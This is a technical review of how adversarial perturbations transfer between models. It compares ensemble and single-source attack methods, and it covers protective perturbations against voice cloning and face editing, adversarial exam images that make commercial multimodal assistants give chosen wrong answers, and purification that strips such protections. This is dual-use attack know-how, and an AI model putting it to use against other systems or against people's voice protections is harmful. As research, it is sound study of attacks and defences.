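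Increasing the number of models from four to 20 gave a much larger gain, about 21 points. But the 20 models also came from eight architectures, so the gain could be due to the number of models, their variety, or both. Separating these effects would require comparing 20 models from one family with 20 from many.

Some model families are also better sources than others. In the CIFAR-10 tests, perturbations trained against three transformers fooled convolutional networks on 37% of images, while those trained against three convolutional networks fooled transformers on only 11%. Huang and colleagues found the same asymmetry among CLIP encoders. Their selection rule mostly chose transformers, which are harder to fool, and the ten encoders it chose most often were trained on several different image collections.

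Even training against a large and varied pool of models does not guarantee transfer. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests on MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, a perturbation trained with all 64 encoders in the pool lowered accuracy by only 4.0%, while one trained on a single encoder lowered it by 5.7%. Perturbations trained on ensembles have also failed to transfer between some vision-language models.

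## Getting more transfer from a single model

An attacker can get more transfer from a single source model by changing either the optimiser or the model itself. Results from these methods are the best evidence against the common claim. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran many such methods with ResNet-50 as the only source. The table compares three of them with the momentum method, which was run on one source and on four.

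| Method | Sources | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Momentum, plain ensemble | 4 | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| GRA | 1 | 46.3% | 61.9% | 72.9% | 70.9% |
| MEF | 1 | 68.4% | 80.8% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 1 | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

GRA averages gradients from several points near the current image, MEF searches for flat regions of the loss, and OPS combines random changes to the image with image transformations. All three beat the four-source ensemble on every transformer, and GRA does so by 5 to 14 points.

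### What the comparison controls for

Every run used the same 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The source models were all convolutional networks, so attacks on the four transformers had to transfer to a different architecture.

However, the ensemble's optimiser used momentum alone, while GRA adds gradient averaging. GRA also computes several gradients per step, so even with one source it needs no less computation than a four-model ensemble. Averaged over the transformers, GRA with one source reached 63%, and the ensemble reached 54%. These results show that good transfer does not require several sources. They don't show how much several sources would add to GRA, because Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of methods from different categories.

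The comparison between the ensemble and GRA also depends on the test models. The ensemble fooled VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 almost every time because it trained on them, while GRA fooled them on 82% to 85% of images. An attacker who expects the target to resemble one of these networks may still prefer the ensemble. GRA did better on eight of the nine models and defences that neither attack trained on. The exception was the purifier NRP, where the ensemble succeeded on 94% of images and GRA on 75%.

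### Averaging gradients around the image

Momentum already averages gradients over past steps, and other refinements from ordinary optimisation add little to it. Average success on the transformers was 23% with momentum alone. Nesterov's method, which computes the gradient at the point to which momentum is about to carry the image, raised this to 25%, while a method based on Adam, an optimiser used for training networks, gave 21%. These two results suggest that any effect of faster convergence on transfer is small, although Wang and colleagues conclude that optimisers that converge faster also transfer better.

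Averaging over nearby images helps much more. Variance tuning, the method of Wang and He, replaces the gradient g(xₜ) with

g(xₜ) + [mean gradient around xₜ₋₁ − g(xₜ₋₁)].

If the image hardly changes between steps, the two single gradients nearly cancel, leaving the mean gradient of the neighbourhood. This mean is the gradient of a blurred loss, in which each value is the average of the losses around it. Blurring removes bumps narrower than the neighbourhood.

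Suppose that a source model's loss depends on one pixel change δ as

δ + 0.05 · sin(100δ),

where the first term is common to all models and the ripple belongs to the source alone. The gradient is 1 + 5 · cos(100δ), which has the wrong sign at about 44% of points. Averaging over all changes within 0.1 on either side shrinks the ripple's contribution from 5 to about 0.27, so the sign is always right.

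This works only because the ripple changes quickly. In the earlier linear example, each model's private gradient was the same everywhere, so averaging over nearby images would not have reduced it. Comparing with a second model would still reveal it, because that model's private gradient points in a different direction. Gradient averaging can therefore replace extra source models only to the extent that a model's peculiarities vary over short distances.

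In the benchmark, variance tuning averaged 47% on the transformers and GRA averaged 63%. GRA also penalises pixels whose gradient changes sign from one step to the next.

### Looking for flat regions

Flatness methods try to find a perturbation that keeps working when the image moves slightly. One of them, RAP, solves

maximise over δ the minimum over n of L(f(x + δ + n), y),

where n is a small extra shift. At each step it finds the nearby shift that most weakens the attack and computes the gradient there. For a shift of length at most r, the inner minimum is approximately

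L(f(x + δ), y) − r · ‖gradient‖.

To first order, the method therefore penalises the length of the gradient, as two other methods, GNP and PGN, do directly.

Their success varied widely in the benchmark. On the transformers, GNP averaged 30%, RAP 43% and PGN 67%. MEF, which also looks for the worst point in a neighbourhood but samples the neighbourhood more carefully, averaged 82%. Aiming for flatness is evidently not enough to ensure high transfer, since GNP and PGN penalise the same quantity but their averages differ by 37 points.

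*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* blames poor results on regions that look flat but have sharp features close by. It distinguishes two measures. Let A be the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack works, and consider all images x′ within a distance ξ of the perturbed image x:

- Zeroth-order flatness is the largest value of A(x′) − A(x).
- First-order flatness is ξ times the largest gradient length at any x′.

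A low value of either measure means a flat region. The paper argues that methods based on either measure alone can converge to the wrong point, and proposes penalising a weighted average of the two.

The argument has a gap. If ξ limits the overall length of the move, the loss can rise by at most the distance moved times the steepest slope on the way, so the zeroth-order measure can never exceed the first-order one. A region that is flat by the first-order measure is therefore flat by both and contains no sharp features. Any misleading flatness must come from features just beyond ξ or from estimating the maximum with too few sample points. A larger neighbourhood or better sampling would address these causes directly, and the strong result of MEF is consistent with that.

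### Varying the input

Developers of image classifiers often crop, shift or recolour the training pictures so that the model does not depend on incidental details. An attacker can apply the same idea to a perturbation by maximising the average of

L(f(T(x + δ)), y)

over random transformations T. The source model's weights stay fixed, but it sees a different version of the perturbed image each time.

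A linear model with four pixels in a row shows why this can help. Suppose the gradient common to all models is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the source's private part is (3, −3, 3, −3). The source's gradient is then (4, −2, 4, −2), so a sign update brightens two pixels and darkens the other two. On a model that has only the common part, these changes cancel. If the pattern continues across the image, averaging the gradients of the original and a copy shifted by one pixel gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and the update brightens all four pixels. Unlike averaging over nearby pixel values, this can remove a private part that is the same for every input, but only if its pattern is finer than the shift.

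All the input-variation methods in the table build on momentum.

| Change to the image | Average success on four transformers |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Shifting (TIM) | 19% |
| Scaling the pixel values (SIM) | 38% |
| Resizing and padding (DIM) | 41% |
| Mixing in a little of another picture (Admix) | 51% |
| Several resized versions per step (DEM) | 65% |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks (BSR) | 77% |

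DEM beats DIM by 25 points using much the same transformation, so averaging more versions at each step accounts for much of its gain. The number of versions is not the only factor, though, since MaskBlock, which averages over copies with different blocks hidden, reached only 28%.

Shifting reduced success on the transformers slightly. To save computation, TIM blurs the gradient instead of creating shifted copies, and the blur makes the perturbation smoother. Against the DiffPure cleaning system, blurring raised success from 13% to 32%, probably because such cleaning removes fine patterns more easily than broad ones.

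The best method also depends on the attack's goal. When the attack had to produce one chosen label, OPS averaged 23% on the transformers, while L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, averaged 74%. L2T had been weaker than OPS in the untargeted test.

OPS's lead in untargeted attacks may not hold in every setting either. Fenaux and colleagues tested it on 68 ordinary ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255, and it raised the models' average error from 24% to 68%. Admix, which was far behind OPS in the benchmark, raised it to 71%. Some attacks in this test used different source models, however, so the results are not a like-for-like comparison.

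### Making the source smoother

The third way to improve transfer is to change the source model. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* starts from the observation that adversarial training makes a model a better source if the budget is small and a worse one if it is large.

The paper explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. The beneficial effect is smoothness. If the loss has a local minimum at a training image x, then for small budgets ε

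maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ½σε²,

where σ is the loss's greatest curvature at x. Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, so it also penalises curvature, and doubling the budget makes the penalty four times as large. The harmful effect is that the model learns from images unlike those that ordinary models learn from, and its gradients become less similar to theirs. In the measurements, curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept declining. Transfer therefore improves at first and later gets worse.

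Developers can also smooth a model without training it on perturbed images. One method is to penalise the length of the training loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. Another is to use sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to look for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The next table shows average success on four unseen models for perturbations trained on a single ResNet-50 with ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet.

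| How the source was trained | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11% | 27% | 59% |
| Adversarial training | 17% | 58% | 97% |
| Penalty on the pixel gradient | 23% | 68% | 96% |
| SAM | 20% | 52% | 86% |
| SAM and a penalty on the logits' gradient | 33% | 77% | 97% |
| Heavy CutMix augmentation | 5% | 8% | 17% |

The attack was the same in every row, so these gains come from the source model alone. At a budget of 8/255, attacks made on the best source model succeed nearly three times as often as those made on the ordinary one.

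Training the source model with CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another and mixes their labels, severely reduced transfer. Varying the images while training the perturbation improves transfer, but training the source on heavily altered images and labels can ruin it. The benchmark's ResNet-50 was also trained with strong augmentation, which may have made it a poor source. If so, GRA beat the ensemble despite this disadvantage.

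The benchmark also includes AWT, which adjusts the source's weights during the attack to make the model smoother and the region around the perturbed image flatter. It averaged 75% on the four transformers, so one smoothed ResNet-50 did better than four ordinary networks with plain averaging. DRA, which retrains the source so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images, averaged 82%. DRA was also unusually strong against the adversarially trained network, where it caused an error rate of 71%, compared with 43% for the ensemble.

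Some methods that alter the source model also use a second model. Model Alignment, for example, retrains the source to agree with a separately trained "witness" model. The attack then uses only the source's gradients, but the retraining has made them depend on the witness.

### Conflicting results on robust sources

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that perturbations made on adversarially trained sources transfer better to every kind of target. It used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' accuracy on images perturbed with a budget of 16, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

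| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

They suggest that robust models rely on meaningful parts of an object, which other models also use, while ordinary models rely more on texture. In one example, a robust network based its answer on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on the feathers and background. A few pictures like this illustrate the idea but do not test it.

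Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary targets: ordinary sources fooled them far more often than defended sources did. Two differences may explain the conflict. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models with a budget of only 2/255, which made them slightly robust, as *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* recommends. They also used an attack budget four times as large as Fenaux and colleagues did. In the ImageNette results, adversarial training added 6 points at an attack budget of 4/255 but 38 points at 16/255.

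The source models that Awad and colleagues compared also differed in more than adversarial training. The researchers downloaded the ordinary models but trained the robust ones themselves, without augmentation for the convolutional networks. If the downloaded models were trained with heavy augmentation, that alone could have made them worse sources.

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer better to defended targets when the source model is more robust. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one source at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used it to attack all the other defended models with nine methods. For every method, the correlation between the source's robustness and the attack's success lay between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the source's robustness is not a significant factor.

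That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. With ten sources, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. A correlation coefficient also detects only steady trends. If success first rises with robustness and then falls, as *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found, the coefficient can be close to zero even though robustness has a large effect. And because all ten sources were defended models, the test didn't compare ordinary sources with slightly robust ones.

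### Early stopping and makeshift ensembles

Stopping the source model's training early could reduce the weaknesses that are specific to it. Nakkiran's experiment with mislabelled images suggests that an early version of a model should have fewer peculiarities. It will also be less accurate, and a source that often misclassifies ordinary images is a poor guide to what would fool an accurate model. The experiment did not test transfer, so it supports only the reasoning behind early stopping.

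An attacker can also turn one model into several. Ghost Networks randomly switches off parts of the source model and varies its internal connections. LGV trains the model further with a high learning rate, saves the weights along the way and attacks the saved versions in random order. MBA fine-tunes the model once to estimate a distribution of plausible weights and draws many versions from it. On the benchmark's four transformers, the average success rate was 25% for Ghost Networks, 45% for LGV and 71% for MBA. The benchmark lists these methods with the attacks that use four source models, though they may have used ResNet-50 alone.

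If so, two of them did much better than the 23% that momentum achieved with the unmodified model, and MBA also beat the real four-model ensemble. Versions of one network share its architecture and most of its training, so using several of them cannot reveal peculiarities that come from either. MBA's result suggests that much of ResNet-50's limitation as a source comes from its particular weights.

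Further training can also destroy what made a source model useful. When Fenaux and colleagues ran LGV from their most robust CIFAR-10 model, ordinary targets misclassified 95% of the perturbed images, compared with at most 33% for the other eight attacks from the same source. But against defended targets, LGV caused errors on only 16% of the images, while the best attack reached 28%. The researchers suspect that LGV's extra training removed the source's robustness, which would explain both results. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* similarly warns that attacking several versions of an already good source may reduce transfer.

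### Does flatness cause transfer?

Many of the successful methods involve some form of smoothing. Gradient averaging smooths the loss, flatness methods avoid sharp regions, and regularised training makes the model itself smoother. The evidence doesn't establish that flatness causes transfer, however.

The absolute flatness of the loss around an image cannot be what causes better transfer. Dividing all the source model's logits by ten leaves its answer to every image unchanged. But around an image that strongly fools the model, the loss now changes only about a tenth as much in any direction, so the region is roughly ten times as flat. The same perturbation still transfers exactly as before. If flatness matters, it must be relative to something else, such as how far the image lies past the decision boundary.

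Perturbations do not always transfer better from a smoother source model. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* found that label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain of the correct label, made models smoother on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. But on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the strongest label smoothing lowered average transfer from 81% to 53%. Penalising the pixel gradient gave much smoother CIFAR-10 models than SAM did, but at a budget of 4/255 their transfer success was 60%, compared with 76% for SAM. On ImageNette the order was reversed. The paper attributes these results to gradient similarity, which can outweigh smoothness.

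*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports that its attack finds flatter regions and transfers better. Both results come from the same change of method, which also samples more varied points around the image, and that extra averaging could improve transfer by itself. As further support, the paper shows that an attack succeeds more often on models where the attacker's loss is lower, but this is little evidence about flatness because loss and success measure nearly the same thing.

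A better test would compare perturbations that differ in flatness but have the same size, have the same effect on the source model and were computed using the same number of gradients. If the flatter ones transferred better, flatness would be more than a by-product of good optimisation. For now, flatness is a plausible contributor to transfer, but averaging may be just as responsible for the success of methods that seek it.

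### What extra sources still add

Extra sources can still help when the single-source method is good. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, varied the number of source encoders for one attack and tested it on six commercial language models that accept images. The attack counted as successful if the model described the altered picture much as it would describe a chosen target picture.

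| Attack | Source encoders | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 1 | 60.0% |
| New method | 2 | 70.3% and 74.9% (two different pairs) |
| New method | 3 | 81.4% |
| New method | 4 | 82.2% |
| Older method | 3 | 46.2% |

Changing the method added 35 points with three source encoders, a larger gain than the 21 points added by going from one encoder to three with the new method. Even with a single encoder, the new method beat the older one with three. The extra encoders still clearly helped, at least up to the third. Nie and colleagues report only one choice of single encoder, and single-source results depend on that choice, so another encoder might have narrowed or widened the gap.

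*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also found that rotating source models improved transfer between image classifiers, though its baseline used four fixed source models instead of one.

The benefit of extra source models also depends on how well the attack already works with one. With a single source model, OPS fools the four transformers on 95% of images, so adding models could raise that by at most 5 points. Extra models could help far more when the attacker chooses the label, where OPS succeeds 23% of the time, or when the perturbation budget is smaller.

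## Perturbations that protect voices, faces and exam questions

People who perturb recordings, photographs or teaching material to protect them publish the files before anyone misuses them. They cannot know which model someone will run on a file or how that person will process it first, so the protection has to transfer.

### Speech that resists voice cloning

Voice-cloning systems can imitate a person from a few seconds of speech. A speaker encoder represents the voice as a vector, which a synthesiser uses to speak new text in that voice. *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023) perturbs the recording to move the vector away from the speaker's real one. People still hear the original speaker, but a clone made from the perturbed recording should sound like someone else.

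Let g be the encoder, x the recording, D the distance between two vectors and M a measure of how audible the change is. The aim is to

maximise D(g(x + δ), g(x)) − α · M(δ),

where α sets the balance between protection and sound quality. The penalty on audible changes takes the place of a fixed perturbation budget.

Because the speaker cannot know which encoder a cloner will use, Yu and colleagues combine the losses of four encoders that differ in architecture, vector length and training data. They assume that every good encoder responds to the features that distinguish voices, so a large enough change to those features should mislead unknown encoders too.

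To test this, they cloned 100 speakers with five systems. They kept 600 clones that sounded right to listeners and passed speaker verification, an automatic check of whether a voice belongs to a particular person. The protection rate is the share of these clones that fail the check once the source recording carries the perturbation. In the table, the first four cloning systems each use one of the four encoders, in the same order as the first four rows. The fifth, ElevenLabs, is a commercial system whose encoder Yu and colleagues could not inspect.

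| Encoders used in training | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AdaIN | 99.6% | 20.4% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 2. GE2E | 4.8% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| 3. H/ASP | 5.6% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 13.6% |
| 4. ViT | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 100% | 8.6% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 99.8% | 3.6% | 36.8% | 88.6% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 24.6% | 90.6% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 74.8% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
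| All four | 99.4% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.7% |

A perturbation trained on one encoder protected almost perfectly against the system that uses that encoder, but its protection rate averaged only 5% against the other three open systems. This drop is steeper than the one between image classifiers, and it strongly supports the common claim that perturbations trained on a single model transfer poorly.

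Yu and colleagues report a protection rate of over 95% even on unknown synthesisers. Only the 97.7% for ElevenLabs supports this, because the other four systems use encoders from the training set. The rows with three encoders also test this, since each leaves out the encoder of one open system. The protection rate was 24.6% for TorToiSe and 74.8% for AdaptVC when their encoders were missing, compared with 91% to 92% for ElevenLabs in the same rows. ElevenLabs therefore seems to have been unusually easy to protect against for an unseen system.

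The gain from extra encoders may also come partly from stronger perturbations. The protected recordings' sound quality, rated automatically on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from about 3.8 with one encoder to 3.4 with four. Yu and colleagues note that disturbing more encoders often requires a larger change to the audio. A fairer comparison would hold the sound quality constant.

Their perturbations also seem to exploit both features that the encoders share and features specific to each one. When the perturbations targeted another speaker's voice, only 13.6% of the clones sounded like that speaker. But when the target was of a different gender, 82.4% took on the target's gender. Yu and colleagues suggest that encoders separate individual speakers in different ways but largely agree on the features that indicate gender. They also designed the training more to move away from the original voice than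 to reach the target, which would lower the 13.6% figure.

Cloning systems often split a recording into segments and combine the segments' vectors. When Yu and colleagues optimised only the combined vector, training ran into local optima because segments whose vectors had already moved far enough masked the lack of progress on others. This problem was unrelated to the number of encoders. They fixed it by giving more weight to the segments whose vectors had moved least.

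### Unfamiliar speaker encoders

In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested AntiFake with all four encoders on OpenVoice and SeedVC, two cloning systems that use other encoders. They cloned the voices of 25 speakers and measured how often two verification systems still accepted the clones, so lower figures mean better protection.

| Cloning system | Encoder used in training | Accepted by first check | Accepted by second check |
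|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | yes | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| SV2TTS | yes | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| TorToiSe | yes | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| DiffVC | yes | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| OpenVoice | no | 43.3% | 40.5% |
| SeedVC | no | 33.1% | 45.5% |

About four in ten clones still passed on the two unfamiliar systems, so the 2023 figure of over 95% does not hold for unknown synthesisers in general.

OpenVoice and SeedVC probably resisted AntiFake for different reasons. Fan and colleagues tested two other protection tools, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, with full access to each cloning system. Both cut acceptance of OpenVoice's clones to 0%, but neither worked on SeedVC. OpenVoice is therefore easy to disrupt with a perturbation made for it, and AntiFake's weak result there is a failure of transfer. Fan and colleagues explain that SeedVC also takes information about the voice directly from the sound spectrum, bypassing the speaker encoder.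 Training the perturbation against more speaker encoders might not protect against such a system.

### One perturbation for several face editors

Similar perturbations can protect photographs from face-editing software. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CMUA-Watermark*, trained one universal perturbation on 128 photographs against four models that change features such as hair colour or add glasses. To make the perturbation visibly spoil the edits, they maximised the difference between each model's edit of the clean photograph and its edit of the perturbed one.

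Perturbations made for different photographs and different models conflicted, so they combined them in two stages. For one model at a time, they first averaged the signs of the gradients over a batch of photographs, which favours features common to many faces. They then merged the resulting perturbation P into the shared perturbation W,

new W = a · W + (1 − a) · P,

with a between 0 and 1, and moved on to the next model.

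Because the updates use only the signs of the gradients, each model's step size determines how much it influences the perturbation. If two models' gradients have opposite signs at a pixel and their updates otherwise have equal weight, the pixel moves in the direction of the larger step. Huang and colleagues therefore searched automatically for step sizes that balanced the four models. The table shows the share of edits that the perturbation spoiled on a test set of about 20,000 celebrity photographs.

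| Face editor | Neither remedy | Two-stage combination | Tuned step sizes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 84.5% | 27% | 99.0% | 100% |
| AGGAN | 99.7% | 92% | 100% | 99.9% |
| AttGAN | 1.5% | 82.5% | 20.4% | 87.1% |
| HiSD | 0.1% | 0% | 5.0% | 99.9% |

With either remedy alone, the perturbation left at least one model almost unaffected or only partly disrupted. With both, it also spoiled 94% to 100% of edits to photographs from two other collections.

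An edit counted as spoiled if the edited area changed by more than a set threshold, but a spoiled edit can still look real. Huang and colleagues therefore also ran a liveness detector, software that checks whether a picture shows a real face. The perturbation cut the share of HiSD's edits that passed with high confidence from 63% to 4%. For AGGAN, the share fell only from 66% to 56%, although almost all of its edits counted as spoiled.

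The training included all four editors, so these results don't measure transfer to unseen ones. They do show that including a model in the training is not enough to protect against it. With tuned step sizes but no two-stage combination, the perturbation rarely worked on AttGAN or HiSD.

### Exam questions and closed assistants

A teacher has an advantage over someone who publishes a recording or a photograph, because there are few popular AI assistants and anyone can query them. In their August 2026 study, Braun and colleagues picked a random wrong answer for each of 300 multiple-choice questions with images, then trained a perturbation with a budget of 16 to make six open-weight models give that answer. The models accept both images and text, and they come from several families, with about 2 to 27 billion parameters. In a separate run with a budget of 8, all six models gave the chosen wrong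 answer for 70% of questions after 100 steps.

Transfer to closed assistants was much weaker. Braun and colleagues tested six from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families, none of which had supplied gradients. For each assistant, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly without the perturbation. The table shows averages over the six assistants.

| Question collection | Still correct | Chosen wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
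|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general images) | 91.3% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| MMMU (expert-level subjects) | 90.4% | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 96.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

Some of these failures have little to do with the choice of source models. For example, models can solve many ScienceQA questions from the text alone, so changing the image has little effect on their answers.

The few successes on MMMU are also hard to interpret. An assistant that answers a difficult question correctly once may get it wrong the next time, with or without a perturbation. On a question with four options, a third of random errors would match the chosen wrong answer, and on MMMU an average of 37% of errors did. Repeated queries give better evidence. Braun and colleagues selected 95 question-assistant pairs and repeated each query 30 times. In 92 pairs, even a cautious estimate of how often the assistant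 gave the chosen answer was higher than the upper estimate of how often honest students would give it. When a perturbation transfers, its effect is therefore usually stable.

Weak transfer is useful here because a teacher can test many questions and keep those that work. Braun and colleagues built a 20-question assignment from questions that worked on three of the assistants. They set its statistical test to catch at least 95% of students who copy their answers from one of the three. If their estimates of how honest students answer are right, the test would wrongly flag fewer than 0.08% of honest students. Under a more cautious assumption about those students, it would wrongly flag about 2%.

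The assignment worked unevenly on the three assistants that were not used to choose its questions. Catching 95% of copying from Gemini 3 Flash would mean wrongly flagging about 0.1% of honest students. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano, the test would wrongly flag more than 25%, too many to be useful. With a second assignment of 30 questions, 24 of them new, the rates for these two fell to 4% and 0.4%. Choosing questions can therefore fit an assignment to particular assistants, even without using their gradients.

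Using six source models did not clearly prevent overfitting during training either. In development tests on five GPT models, doubling the training steps from 50 to 100 lowered the average rate of chosen answers from 7.2% to 4.6%. When training also cropped and resized the image at random, the rate was 8.7% after either 50 or 100 steps. The differences are only a few questions per assistant, but they suggest that the perturbation was fitting the exact way the source models received the image.

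### Overfitting to one processing step

People often compress, crop or filter a file before using it. If x is the original file, T is such a step and f is the model, the perturbation δ has to work on f(T(x + δ)), which is in effect a different model. A perturbation can therefore overfit to a processing step much as it can to a model.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, measured this for 30 processing steps. They protected photographs against SimSwap, a model that puts one person's face onto another's picture, and had full access to the model. They measured the similarity between the swapped face and the protected person, where a lower value means better protection. Without protection, the similarity averaged 0.52.

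Perturbations trained on noisy images lowered the similarity to between 0.27 and 0.32 on noisy test images. But on blurred images the similarity stayed at 0.52 to 0.53, so the protection almost completely failed. Perturbations trained with one kind of blur, however, worked on images with blur, noise or colour changes, with similarities of 0.24 to 0.38. This is probably because blur removes fine patterns, so training with it favours broad ones, which can also survive noise.

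Training on a mixture of steps is the usual remedy. Yao and colleagues compared an equal mixture with one in which a neural network learned how often to use each step for each photograph. The table shows the similarity on test photographs.

| Training | No processing | All 30 steps, average | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Unprocessed images only | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
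| Equal mixture | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Learned mixture | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The equal mixture improved protection on processed images but weakened it on unprocessed ones. The learned mixture avoided this trade-off by giving more weight to some kinds of blur and noise and little to steps such as hue changes, which had led to poor transfer.

Training on varied processing helps only if the variety is well chosen. In another test, Yao and colleagues trained on some categories of processing and tested on others. The equal mixture gave a similarity of 0.36, worse than the 0.34 from training with no processing. The learned mixture reached 0.28, but it had an advantage because the network had adjusted its choices using two more categories.

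### Removing the perturbation

Someone who suspects that a recording is protected can also try to remove the perturbation. Purification methods do this by rebuilding the recording with a generative model trained on clean speech. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan and colleagues compared existing methods with a new one that first removes the perturbation and then uses the spoken text to restore details of the speech. The table shows how many clones passed the second verification check, averaged over the cloning systems.

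| Protection | No purification | AudioPure (existing method) | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 77.7% | 86.1% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.9% | 71.2% | 83.0% |
| AntiFake | 16.4% | 45.1% | 76.2% |

Of the three tools, AntiFake resisted AudioPure best. Its four encoders may have helped, but its perturbation may also have been stronger, since the test did not set the same limit on perturbation size for all three tools. AntiFake lost most of this advantage against the new method.

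Yu and colleagues found AntiFake fairly robust to simpler processing, such as resampling and filtering, and Fan and colleagues' results largely agree. In Fan's results, the best of these simple methods hardly changed the average acceptance rate on the first check and lowered it on the second. The disagreement about AntiFake's strength therefore comes mainly from the newer purification methods.

Purification can damage the voice, so a low acceptance rate afterward does not prove that the protection survived. The purification method DualPure lowered the acceptance rate of clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings from 16% to 1%. A fair test would also purify unprotected recordings and measure how many of their clones are accepted.

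Protectors can include the purification step in training, just as they can include blur or noise. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC on one cloning system, assuming the protector knew everything about the new purification method, and more than 80% of clones still passed. Because the method runs through many steps, Fan and colleagues had to approximate the gradients, so a better approximation might give stronger protection.

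### Relying on a protection after publication

An average protection rate is a poor guide to the risk for one person, because the cloner can choose the model and try again. If each attempt failed 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real attempts are not independent, but the choice of model matters even more than assuming independence would suggest. AntiFake's average acceptance rate of about 16% combines rates below 6% on familiar encoders with rates above 30% on unfamiliar ones. Someone who tries several systems can keep the best clone.

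The protector also cannot update a file that others have already copied. In WashU Engineering's *Defending your voice against deepfakes*, Zhang, one of AntiFake's developers, expects the general strategy to remain effective "even if the engineering specifics may need to shift". But improvements help only recordings published afterwards, and anyone with an older recording can apply the latest cloning and purification methods to it.

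These tools can still make casual misuse harder, particularly when the person cloning a voice uses a familiar system and doesn't process the recording. But they are a weak basis for decisions such as whether to publish sensitive recordings that would otherwise stay private. Fan and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security". Protection claims would be more informative if they included the names of the encoders left out of training and the worst result among them, with and without purification.

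Teachers can update their protection by testing new questions whenever an assistant changes, and not every question needs to work. Their main risk is accusing an honest student. Braun and colleagues recommend treating a match as a reason to review the student's work, not as proof of cheating.
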